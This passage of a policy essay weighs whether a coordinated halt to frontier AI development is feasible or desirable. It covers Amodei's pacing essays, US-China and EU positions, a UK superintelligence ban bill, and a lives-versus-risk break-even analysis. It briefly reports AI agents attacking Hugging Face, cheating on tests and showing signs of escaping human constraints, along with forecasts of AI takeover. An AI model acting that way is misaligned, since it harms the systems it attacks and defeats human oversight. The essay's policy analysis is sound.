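In November Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. Only the first reason concerns rivals, and it counts against a unilateral halt but not against one that also binds authoritarian states. The other two concern whether a halt would be desirable.

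The same essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The speed limits come close to a halt on one kind of work, although Amodei doesn't call them that. He seems to accept a halt on that work but not on AI development in general.

By early December he had softened a little more. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined, but doubted it would last. He preferred a mix of national regulation, chip export controls, limits on distillation and faster adoption of safeguards, which he thought might gain one or two years for safety research. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run, the main stage of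 training a new model, until at least January 2027.

In January, then, Amodei was describing a prisoner's dilemma, in which the other side would continue whatever the democracies did. His December account was closer to a stag hunt in which each side would stop if it trusted the other to stop too, but that trust is lacking. If that is his view, better verification should make him more willing to support a halt. On his January account, verification would have mattered only if the halt could also be enforced.

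### The companies' response

The heads of rival companies answered within a day, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the "details need working through". Only Altman made a specific promise, and it did not include slowing development.

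Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a separate statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development. Three days after Amodei's essay, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) described what was still missing. The companies had no common standard for pacing, which could mean limiting capabilities, compute, or the share of resources a company devotes to new models instead of running existing ones. They also needed a way to check compliance, but the science of verification was still at an early stage. The government, in turn, had to remove legal obstacles and bind any company that refused to join. Leicht thought that even one major developer outside the agreement would leave almost as much risk as before.

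Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives produce a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow. Rules that keep companies in their current order benefit the leader, so rivals have reason to be suspicious even if Amodei is sincere. Regulators or independent evaluators could set the pace of development with less of a conflict of interest.

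American competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by several companies to delay better products looks a lot like an agreement to limit output. A safety motive may not be a valid defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that any exception was up to Congress.

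The 2023 letter had the same problem, since its signatories asked competitors to pause together. In September 2026, The Business Times wrote that it was unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow coordinated pacing. Leicht and Singer note that some people think Trump could use competition law to block it.

Competition law is a real obstacle to a halt arranged by companies, but there are ways around it. Each company can slow down on its own, agreements on safety tests are legally less risky than agreements on speed, and Congress could pass an exemption. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and protect them against antitrust suits. If Congress imposed a moratorium by law, the companies would not need to agree on anything, so competition law would not be an obstacle.

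### What the United States has committed itself to

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred term for artificial intelligence) with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of control. A frontier company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

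The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and created no regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters the companies should police themselves. None of the companies promised to slow down, stop or delay a training run. The outside auditor is a step towards Amodei's embedded evaluators, but an auditor who assesses a company's controls may see much less than someone with an employee's access.

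Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

Trump's own statements that autumn went back and forth. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed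 careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

These statements are not binding, even on Trump. An agreed halt that also stopped China would meet the condition he set in early November, but his statement two weeks later would rule out almost any halt, even an agreed one.

### What China has committed itself to

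Chinese officials rejected Amodei's plan within days. The foreign ministry called it "fearmongering", Leicht and Singer report, and the commerce ministry said it was further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Amodei had asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, to stop smuggling, and to prevent Chinese companies from renting foreign data centres remotely. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes how the state-run Global Times then gathered researchers to criticise the plan. One of them, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly trying to widen the American lead.

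The complaint has some merit. Export controls help the United States to slow down alone, because a longer lead gives its companies more time to be careful. But they also make it harder to persuade China to accept an agreement, since Chinese officials may conclude that the real aim is to keep their country behind. The Baruch Plan failed partly because of a similar suspicion. Amodei can reply that China has not offered to stop, and that giving up the controls first would lose both the lead and a bargaining chip. The United States could reconcile the two policies by offering to relax the controls in return for a halt that inspectors can verify.

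Singer thinks the rejection probably reflects the rivalry between the two countries, and that Beijing could change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. President Xi Jinping said during his visit to Washington in September that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

In November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further in *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement by AI, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

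The essay is evidence about d, the size of the danger as Beijing sees it, because the party controls what Qiushi publishes, though it does not commit the Chinese government to any policy. An American who assumes that Chinese leaders do not worry about losing control of AI has to explain why their journal prints such warnings. A sceptic could answer that Beijing loses nothing by printing them and may encourage the Americans to slow down.

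Legislation would mean more, and on 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up its work on AI laws and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could eventually cover training as well as release, and they would bind Chinese companies. But the agency only announced a plan and did not limit training, and a Chinese law alone would not let American inspectors check that companies obeyed it.

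### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

At the end of Xi's visit, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and scheduled talks on AI for November, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*.

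On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described plans for talks with China on AI. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A direct channel would let each side warn the other about a serious incident. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert, or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

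The channel commits the two countries to talking during an emergency but does not limit which AI models either may train. It could still help with a later halt. If China warned the United States about an accident in one of its laboratories, American officials would have better evidence that Beijing shared their fear and would gain practice in judging whether its statements were true. But a government can stay silent about an accident, so the channel cannot replace inspections.

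The Toda Peace Institute argues that coordination among democracies cannot contain a risk on the scale that Amodei describes. It asks the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big jump in capabilities, drawing on arms control methods that work between rivals with little trust. It would also give the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems to a body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition. This would meet the Chinese objection to an American plan, but it would probably be slow, and the United States and China could ignore a body that neither of them wanted.

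### The European Union's position

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed pacing frontier AI models in her State of the Union address on 16 September. She also promised closer cooperation on AI safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her speech did not change the AI Act, which sets no limit on training.

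The EU has few frontier developers, so it would give up much less than the United States or China by supporting a halt. Its main leverage is over the supply of chips. The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's lithography machines and could require the buyer's country to accept inspections before future sales. Von der Leyen's call for pacing did not commit the Netherlands to this condition.

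## What Britain could do

The British government can decide what developers may do in Britain and what foreign companies may sell there, and it can try to influence what other states agree to. It has these options even though Britain has no equivalent of ASML and most of the companies that train frontier models are American or Chinese. Even so, its ministers have often talked as if the country could only keep up with others or fall behind them.

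Britain has more power over AI development than it appears to. Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, but its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, so a British law could reach some frontier work directly, though Google might then move that work abroad. Britain has less power as a market, because it accounts for only about 3% of the world economy. Its influence over other governments is harder to measure, and rests partly on AISI's reputation and, in 2027, on chairing the G20 group of large economies.

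### How the ministers' reasons changed

In 2023 Tugendhat and Dowden said that nobody could stop AI. Labour ministers, in government since July 2024, mostly argue instead that a halt would be bad for Britain, or that Britain cannot impose one alone.

On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked the government what plans it had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026). The following week a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate "where necessary", but without stifling innovation or making Britain less competitive, according to Westminster Brief. The Conservatives had said much the same in their March 2023 white paper.

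Liz Kendall gave a more specific reason later in 2026, as technology secretary. She said a pause would leave AI "to be exploited by other nations to their advantage and our disadvantage". She shared Tugendhat's concern about rivals but did not repeat his claim that AI is unstoppable. Her argument depends on Britain being able to pause, since otherwise other nations would have nothing to exploit.

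PauseAI's British branch replied that it wanted an international agreement, not a unilateral halt. Its director, Joseph Miller, expected the country that hosted the Bletchley summit "to lead it, not duck it". The group also took up Kendall's concern that five companies control most of the world's AI compute. It argued that those companies will gain unprecedented economic and political power if they automate large parts of the economy.

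PauseAI is right that Kendall's objection does not apply to an agreement that binds the other nations too, although she could answer that nobody is offering one. Her objection is not very strong against a unilateral British halt either, because the United States and China already train nearly all the frontier models and would be only slightly further ahead if Britain stopped. Britain would still lose something substantial, mainly DeepMind's work in London and the jobs, tax and expertise that come with it.

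Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that he rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

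Reynolds pointed out that the leading models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China, so this was "not something any one country could pass a law for" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He is right about Britain, and right that no single country could halt AI development everywhere. But the US Congress could stop most of the leading developers with one law. His point is also a good reason to seek a treaty, which PauseAI wants. It also weakens Kendall's argument, because if Britain develops so few of the leading models, other nations would gain little from a British pause.

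### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September 2026. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control, and that building one in Britain would amount to "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

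The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement did not specify which work counts as developing superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft that may differ in detail from the version before Parliament, defines superintelligence by the harm a system could do rather than how intelligent it is. An AI system qualifies if it could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

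Nobody could safely test a finished system against that definition, so the draft also restricts the steps that lead towards one:

- Developers may not let AI do AI research largely by itself. The ban applies when an AI shapes the goals or methods of the research and no person has approved them before each important stage.
- Developers must take precautions against making AI better at doing four things without human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. The home secretary would set the precautions, which must include filtering the training data.
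- Designated suppliers of AI compute must keep a register of their customers, how much each one gets and, as far as they know, what for.
- Inspectors may enter business premises and test AI systems there. The home secretary may order a company to stop an activity for up to six months at a time if one of the four abilities is becoming dangerous, even if the company has broken no rule.

People who developed superintelligence, or let AI do AI research by itself, could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of its models.

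These restrictions go further than a ban on superintelligence might suggest. Under the draft, work designed to make an AI materially better at autonomous hacking counts as helping to develop superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security firm might therefore commit a serious crime by training an AI to break into its clients' systems so that they can fix the flaws.

Frontier developers would have a similar problem, because general models have become much better at hacking as they have improved at other things. Whenever a developer's work led to a material improvement in hacking, a court would presume that the work had carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person would not have. Even so, few companies would want to train a frontier model in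 Britain on those terms, so the bill might halt most such training.

That makes the bill easier to enforce than the 2025 statement, since inspectors can check whether people approve an AI's research plans or whether a model has improved at hacking. But the draft leaves experts to judge what counts as a "material" improvement. A developer also may not know how good a model will be at hacking until after training it.

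### Support in Parliament and the government's refusal

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Members of several parties signed, including Labour's John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

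On 13 November, the Commons was due to debate the bill at its second reading, when MPs first vote on a bill's general principles. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists 22 other private members' bills for that day but not this one, so MPs apparently neither debated it nor voted on it. Bills without government support rarely get enough time to become law, and those introduced under the Ten Minute Rule have to wait behind the bills of MPs who won a ballot. The outcome is therefore weak evidence of how many MPs would have voted for a ban.

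Sobel had argued in PoliticsHome that the bill would force the government to confront the threat. He had also joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. A few days after the missed second reading, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was preparing to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

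Ministers had not ruled out every kind of law. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told a Commons committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) described the government in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* as struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. In December, Reynolds seemed to narrow the options, at least for laws Britain would pass alone.

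### Public opinion

British voters seem keener on a ban than their government is. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and TIME reported the results the next month. Of those surveyed, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, 63% favoured banning AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful, and 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

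The American figure is similar, at 64% in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, but that question described a pause with a condition for ending it, while the British question described a ban.

Campaigners for a ban commissioned both polls, and respondents may have had very different systems in mind when they read "smarter-than-human". Reynolds could also reply that people can tell a pollster they support a ban without giving anything up. To test his argument, a pollster would have to ask whether people would still want a British ban if other countries carried on and Britain lost access to the best models. Support would probably be lower, but it might not disappear, because many people might not miss the newest model very much.

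### What a British ban would change

The ban in ControlAI's draft covers a project if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. If researchers in London designed a model, a court could well decide that the ban applied even though Google trained the model in an American data centre.

A British ban would not apply to work done wholly abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic could carry on in California and Moonshot in China, and Google could move its London researchers or hire others elsewhere. If people in Britain account for a tenth of the world's progress towards superintelligence, and half of that work moves abroad after a ban, global progress would slow by 5%. A system otherwise three years away would arrive about two months late. These numbers are invented, but the direct delay would be short under any plausible ones.

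A ban would also do little to protect Britain from a superintelligence built abroad. Sobel's "rogue power" would be just as dangerous if it ran in a Texan data centre with an internet connection. The draft allows for this by requiring the government to prepare plans for a superintelligence developed abroad and rehearse them every six months.

The better argument for a British ban is that it would make an international one easier. Britain would already have the offences, the inspectors and a register of who uses large amounts of compute, and other countries could see which parts worked. The home secretary would also have a legal duty to seek a worldwide ban and to hold a meeting of ministers about it at least twice a year. That duty would prevent a British government from quietly dropping the meetings, though other governments could still ignore the invitations.

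A ban in the United States would have a much larger direct effect. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. The pause would stop most of the leading companies at once. Out-Law thought the proposal was unlikely to advance because the Trump administration supports AI development.

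### Conditions for selling AI in Britain

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, believes Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. It can do so wherever the developer is based. In 2023, for example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to meet conditions set by Italy's regulator.

Reynolds fears that the companies would stay away instead. A company will accept British rules if they add less to its costs than it earns in Britain. If Parliament asked for tests that the EU already requires, the extra cost would be small and few companies would leave. If it asked for something that no other country wanted, such as a six-month wait before each release, a company might well decide that Britain, with 3% of the world economy, was not worth the extra cost. So his warning is reasonable for some laws, but it is not a reason to reject all of them.

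AISI often tests American models before release, but only because the companies let it. Officials also fear that AISI could lose this early access if Britain creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. The government would want to know early about results like AISI's recent finding that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours. But if a company can withdraw its cooperation whenever Britain considers a law, AISI is in a weak position to give that company unwelcome findings.

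Britain could also lose access to American AI models without passing any law. In June 2026, British customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days because of a US government order. Staying on good terms with American developers does not protect Britain against such orders.

Conditions on sale would be more useful for enforcing an existing agreement than for halting development on their own, since a company could train whatever it liked and sell it elsewhere. Members of the Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, which gave those countries a reason to join. A group of countries could similarly refuse to buy AI from developers that ignored an agreed halt. Britain alone would have little influence, but the EU, Japan and Canada together would be a market that few companies could afford to lose.

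### The Manchester Compact

Burnham went further than any earlier British prime minister when he spoke to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement and improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, quotes his statement calling this a "dangerous tipping point". He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and he asked AISI to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks.

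Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency, with four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
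4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

Burnham is asking for an international agreement because of something that has not happened yet. In 2023, by contrast, Camrose wanted regulation to follow observable evidence, and Sunak told people not to lose sleep over losing control of AI. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, whereas Dowden had compared AI to a tide.

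But Burnham did not propose stopping any work on AI. His guardrails include no limit on training or automated AI research, and no penalty for developers that fail to meet them. The effect of the guardrail about control would depend largely on how strictly governments read it. If they treated it as a condition for building a system, nobody could build a self-improving AI without first showing that people could control it, which would be close to the halt that the 2025 statement called for. If they treated it only as an aim, it would add little to Tugendhat's hope that researchers would solve alignment before AGI arrived.

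Reynolds made the weaker reading more likely six days later, when he refused to make independent testing compulsory in Britain. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, said on the same BBC programme that AI training should pause. The government's position is consistent, because if every G20 country required the tests at once, developers would have nowhere more lenient to go and Britain would not lose access by requiring them. But it is still awkward for Britain to ask other countries for checks it has declined to impose at home.

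The G20 is a sensible place to ask. Its members include the United States, China, the EU, Japan and South Korea, the last two of which matter to the supply of chips. Taiwan, which also matters to that supply, is not a member. The group works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the Compact will be only as strong as the United States and China allow.

Peers who want Britain to lead on a moratorium cite the Warnock committee, which proposed in the 1980s that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. In the Lords debate in January, a speaker recalled Baroness Harding's use of this example. Westminster Brief records the argument that the committee helped to set a global standard long before scientists could grow embryos past that limit, and that superintelligence is at the same stage now.

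The example shows that a medium-sized country can set a limit that others copy. But Britain had produced the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation, which gave it authority in the field, and the rule barely restricted scientists at the time because they could not yet keep embryos alive that long. A limit on work towards superintelligence would cost the leading AI companies a great deal from the first day.

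Britain could make the Compact more than a statement of principles by naming one kind of work that members would ban until inspectors could check it. The obvious candidate is AI research done by AI systems without human approval, because this is the danger Burnham described, and ControlAI has already drafted a definition of it. Britain could also offer to be inspected first, by opening its large data centres and, if Google agreed, DeepMind's London offices to foreign experts. Britain would not have to stop before anyone else, and American and Chinese officials could see what an inspection involves before they had to accept one themselves.

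## Whether a halt would do more good than harm

In November 2026 Amodei called a halt undesirable as well as infeasible. If it is undesirable, Britain should not spend its G20 presidency seeking one, however good the inspections. Even if the United States and China could stop frontier training together and check that both had stopped, each year of the halt would delay any good the next models would do. Whether the delay was worth it would depend on how much safer people could make those models in the meantime.

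### The case for taking more time

Making AI safe takes time, and if developers build a system before they know how to control it, they may not get a second attempt. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, made this argument in a March 2026 essay. He assumes that in some realistic futures humanity survives only if developers slow down considerably. Someone who accepts this but opposes any slowdown has in effect decided that "our plan is to die" in those futures.

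Most engineering mistakes leave a chance to fix the design. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the fault and the manufacturer fixes it in the other aircraft. Nobody could fix a superintelligence that had already taken control. The chance of such a disaster therefore does not have to be high to justify some delay, as long as more work would reduce it.

Carlsmith wants governments and companies to start by "building the brakes", so that they can stop if they get stronger evidence that they need to. Within a country, he would regulate AI much like airliners and nuclear power stations. Before each potentially dangerous step, a company would have to write a safety case, a detailed argument that the step is safe, and could not legally proceed until a neutral body had certified the case. This would produce a series of halts of varying length, each ending when the company met the standard.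 Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve alignment for good.

### Whether AI is outrunning its safeguards

The best evidence on the speed of AI progress comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

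METR had access to internal data, but it studied only one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The danger of faster progress also depends on whether safety work speeds up. If AI progress doubles in speed while safety work stays at its current pace, a safeguard that takes a year to develop has to cope with what would previously have been two years of progress.

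There are signs that safeguards are falling behind. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the companies have safety standards that they share.

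The alignment researcher Paul Christiano went further after METR's report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks AI systems could take control within six to 12 months, and he wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Many others are sceptical. No AI has ever taken over a country, so Christiano has to estimate this risk by judgement rather than from past cases. The evidence that AI is speeding up is much better than the evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

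### What researchers would do with the time

Amodei objected to a pause in 2023 because he thought researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. Researchers who study how an AI system deceives people or cheats on its tests need a system that can do these things reasonably well. Amodei thought the models of 2023 could not, so researchers could have written theories about these dangers but would have struggled to test those theories.

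*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) made much the same objection. Developers align a model by watching what it does wrong, correcting it and trying again. A pause would have limited this work to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought developers could already align fairly well. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to study, so they mostly wrote theory and ran toy experiments. MIRI later admitted that its work from that period had failed.

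Belrose's history is a little one-sided. One of the essay's main examples of progress is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers they prefer. Researchers had demonstrated the method on video games and simulated robots by 2017, well before anyone used it to turn language models into assistants. Some work done without advanced models therefore proved very useful later, though nobody could have predicted which work would.

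By 2026 Amodei thought the situation had changed completely. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. Researchers can now take an agent that has cheated or attacked something, change how they train it, and see whether the behaviour disappears. This is why he now values an extra year or two so highly. Belrose's argument about feedback would now favour a halt more than it did in 2023, because researchers would be left with models that show many of the failures they need to study.

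The main reply to Amodei is that much of the necessary work, such as training inspectors and registering computing clusters, never depended on advanced models. *We're Not Ready* warned in 2023 that good enough information security alone could take years to build, and that alignment might take decades. Its author would have chosen a worldwide pause at the time. The secure chip mechanisms that MIRI's draft agreement relies on would take an estimated two to five years to develop, so engineers who had started in 2023 might be finishing the first ones now.

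Amodei's plan for pacing depends on outside evaluators and on ways for companies to check each other, neither of which required a model from 2026. In June 2026, he wrote that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far focused on measures that keep options open, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. He conceded that these measures were "not enough", though they had felt like all that was possible.

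This reply shows that governments should have started earlier, but it does not quite show that developers should have stopped. Setting up an inspectorate takes about as long whether the best model is GPT-4 or GPT-6, so a six-month pause in either 2023 or 2026 gives officials the same six extra months before the next dangerous capability arrives. But alignment researchers gain much more from the later pause. If developers were only ever going to stop for six months, Amodei is right that they did better to wait.

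Forgoing a pause in 2023 did not guarantee one later, because the signatories of the open letter had no promise that the companies would stop when the models became more interesting. The signatories also hoped that a pause would push governments to act, and a pause in 2023 would have let officials practise monitoring the companies while there were fewer chips to count. But people might have decided that the pause had been pointless and refused to repeat it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause can backfire. Nobody knows which effect would have been larger.

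Advocates also disagree about how much time is enough. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecast in November that AI would be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI speeding up their work. He thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Since the American lead over China is far shorter than that, he wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

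Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks "very small", because so much depends on how they train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this instead of arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards mostly work on today's models, apart from the economic and social effects. The dispute is about whether such methods will still work on a system more intelligent than the people testing it.

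The length of a useful halt also depends on who does the research. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares doubt that people are clever enough to solve alignment, so they would first use the halt to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing biological brains, since researchers would have to develop the techniques and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work. He prefers to have AI systems do most of the alignment research, which is faster but requires a halt that still lets people run capable models on many chips. People would also have to trust the AI systems doing this research, even though the research is partly meant to establish whether such systems can be trusted.

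### How many lives a delay would cost

The most serious harm from a halt is that people may die of diseases AI would have helped to cure. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year out of 8.2 billion, or 0.73%. Suppose AI would eventually prevent a share s of those deaths. If a halt puts off every later medical advance by one year, it costs about s × 60 million lives, whether the first cures arrive in 2028 or 2038. Now suppose that a year of safety work lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by x percentage points. Counting only people now alive, the halt breaks even when

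x = 0.73 × s

If AI would prevent half of all deaths, delaying it by a year would result in about 30 million more deaths. To break even, the delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points, since 0.37% of 8.2 billion people is also about 30 million. The last two columns of the table show how the break-even point changes if one counts life-years or future generations.

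| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost in a one-year delay | Break-even, counting lives | Break-even, counting life-years | Break-even, including future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 million | 0.73 points | 0.18 points | 0.04 points |
| 50% | 30 million | 0.37 points | 0.09 points | 0.02 points |
| 10% | 6 million | 0.07 points | 0.02 points | 0.004 points |
| 1% | 600,000 | 0.007 points | 0.002 points | 0.0004 points |

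In the life-years column, AI is assumed to cure diseases but not to stop ageing. Many of the people it saves are already old and gain perhaps ten years each, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person, so the break-even point falls to a quarter of its previous value. If AI also stopped ageing, an 80-year-old it saved would gain about as many years as extinction would take from anyone else, and the break-even point would return to 0.73 × s.

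The last column again counts lives but adds people not yet born. If about 130 million people are born each year for another thousand years, extinction would prevent about 130 billion lives and end 8.2 billion. The total is about 17 times the number of people now alive, so the break-even point is about 17 times lower. A longer future would lower it further.

But anyone who cares about future people also has to consider the other ways humanity could die out during a halt. Carlsmith uses a figure of 0.1% a year for risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If a safe superintelligence would remove all of that risk, a year's halt has to cut the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to make up for the delay. Carlsmith concludes that a halt is worth continuing if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year, depending on whose interests count. He thinks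 safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

Whether a year of research could reduce the risk enough to justify a halt depends on how high the risk is to begin with. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a year of research removes a tenth of that, the risk falls by one percentage point, which is more than any figure in the table. If the chance is only 1%, the same research removes 0.1 points, which is too little to justify a halt for someone who counts only people alive today and thinks AI would prevent more than about 14% of deaths. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who would maintain a halt for a risk of 1% or less without asking how quickly the risk was falling.

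The share s should include only deaths that the halted work would have prevented. A halt on frontier training would leave existing models in use, and most proposals would allow specialised medical AI to continue. Even without a halt, new drugs would need clinical trials. These points make s smaller than the more hopeful forecasts suggest, although a superintelligence might find treatments that no existing system could.

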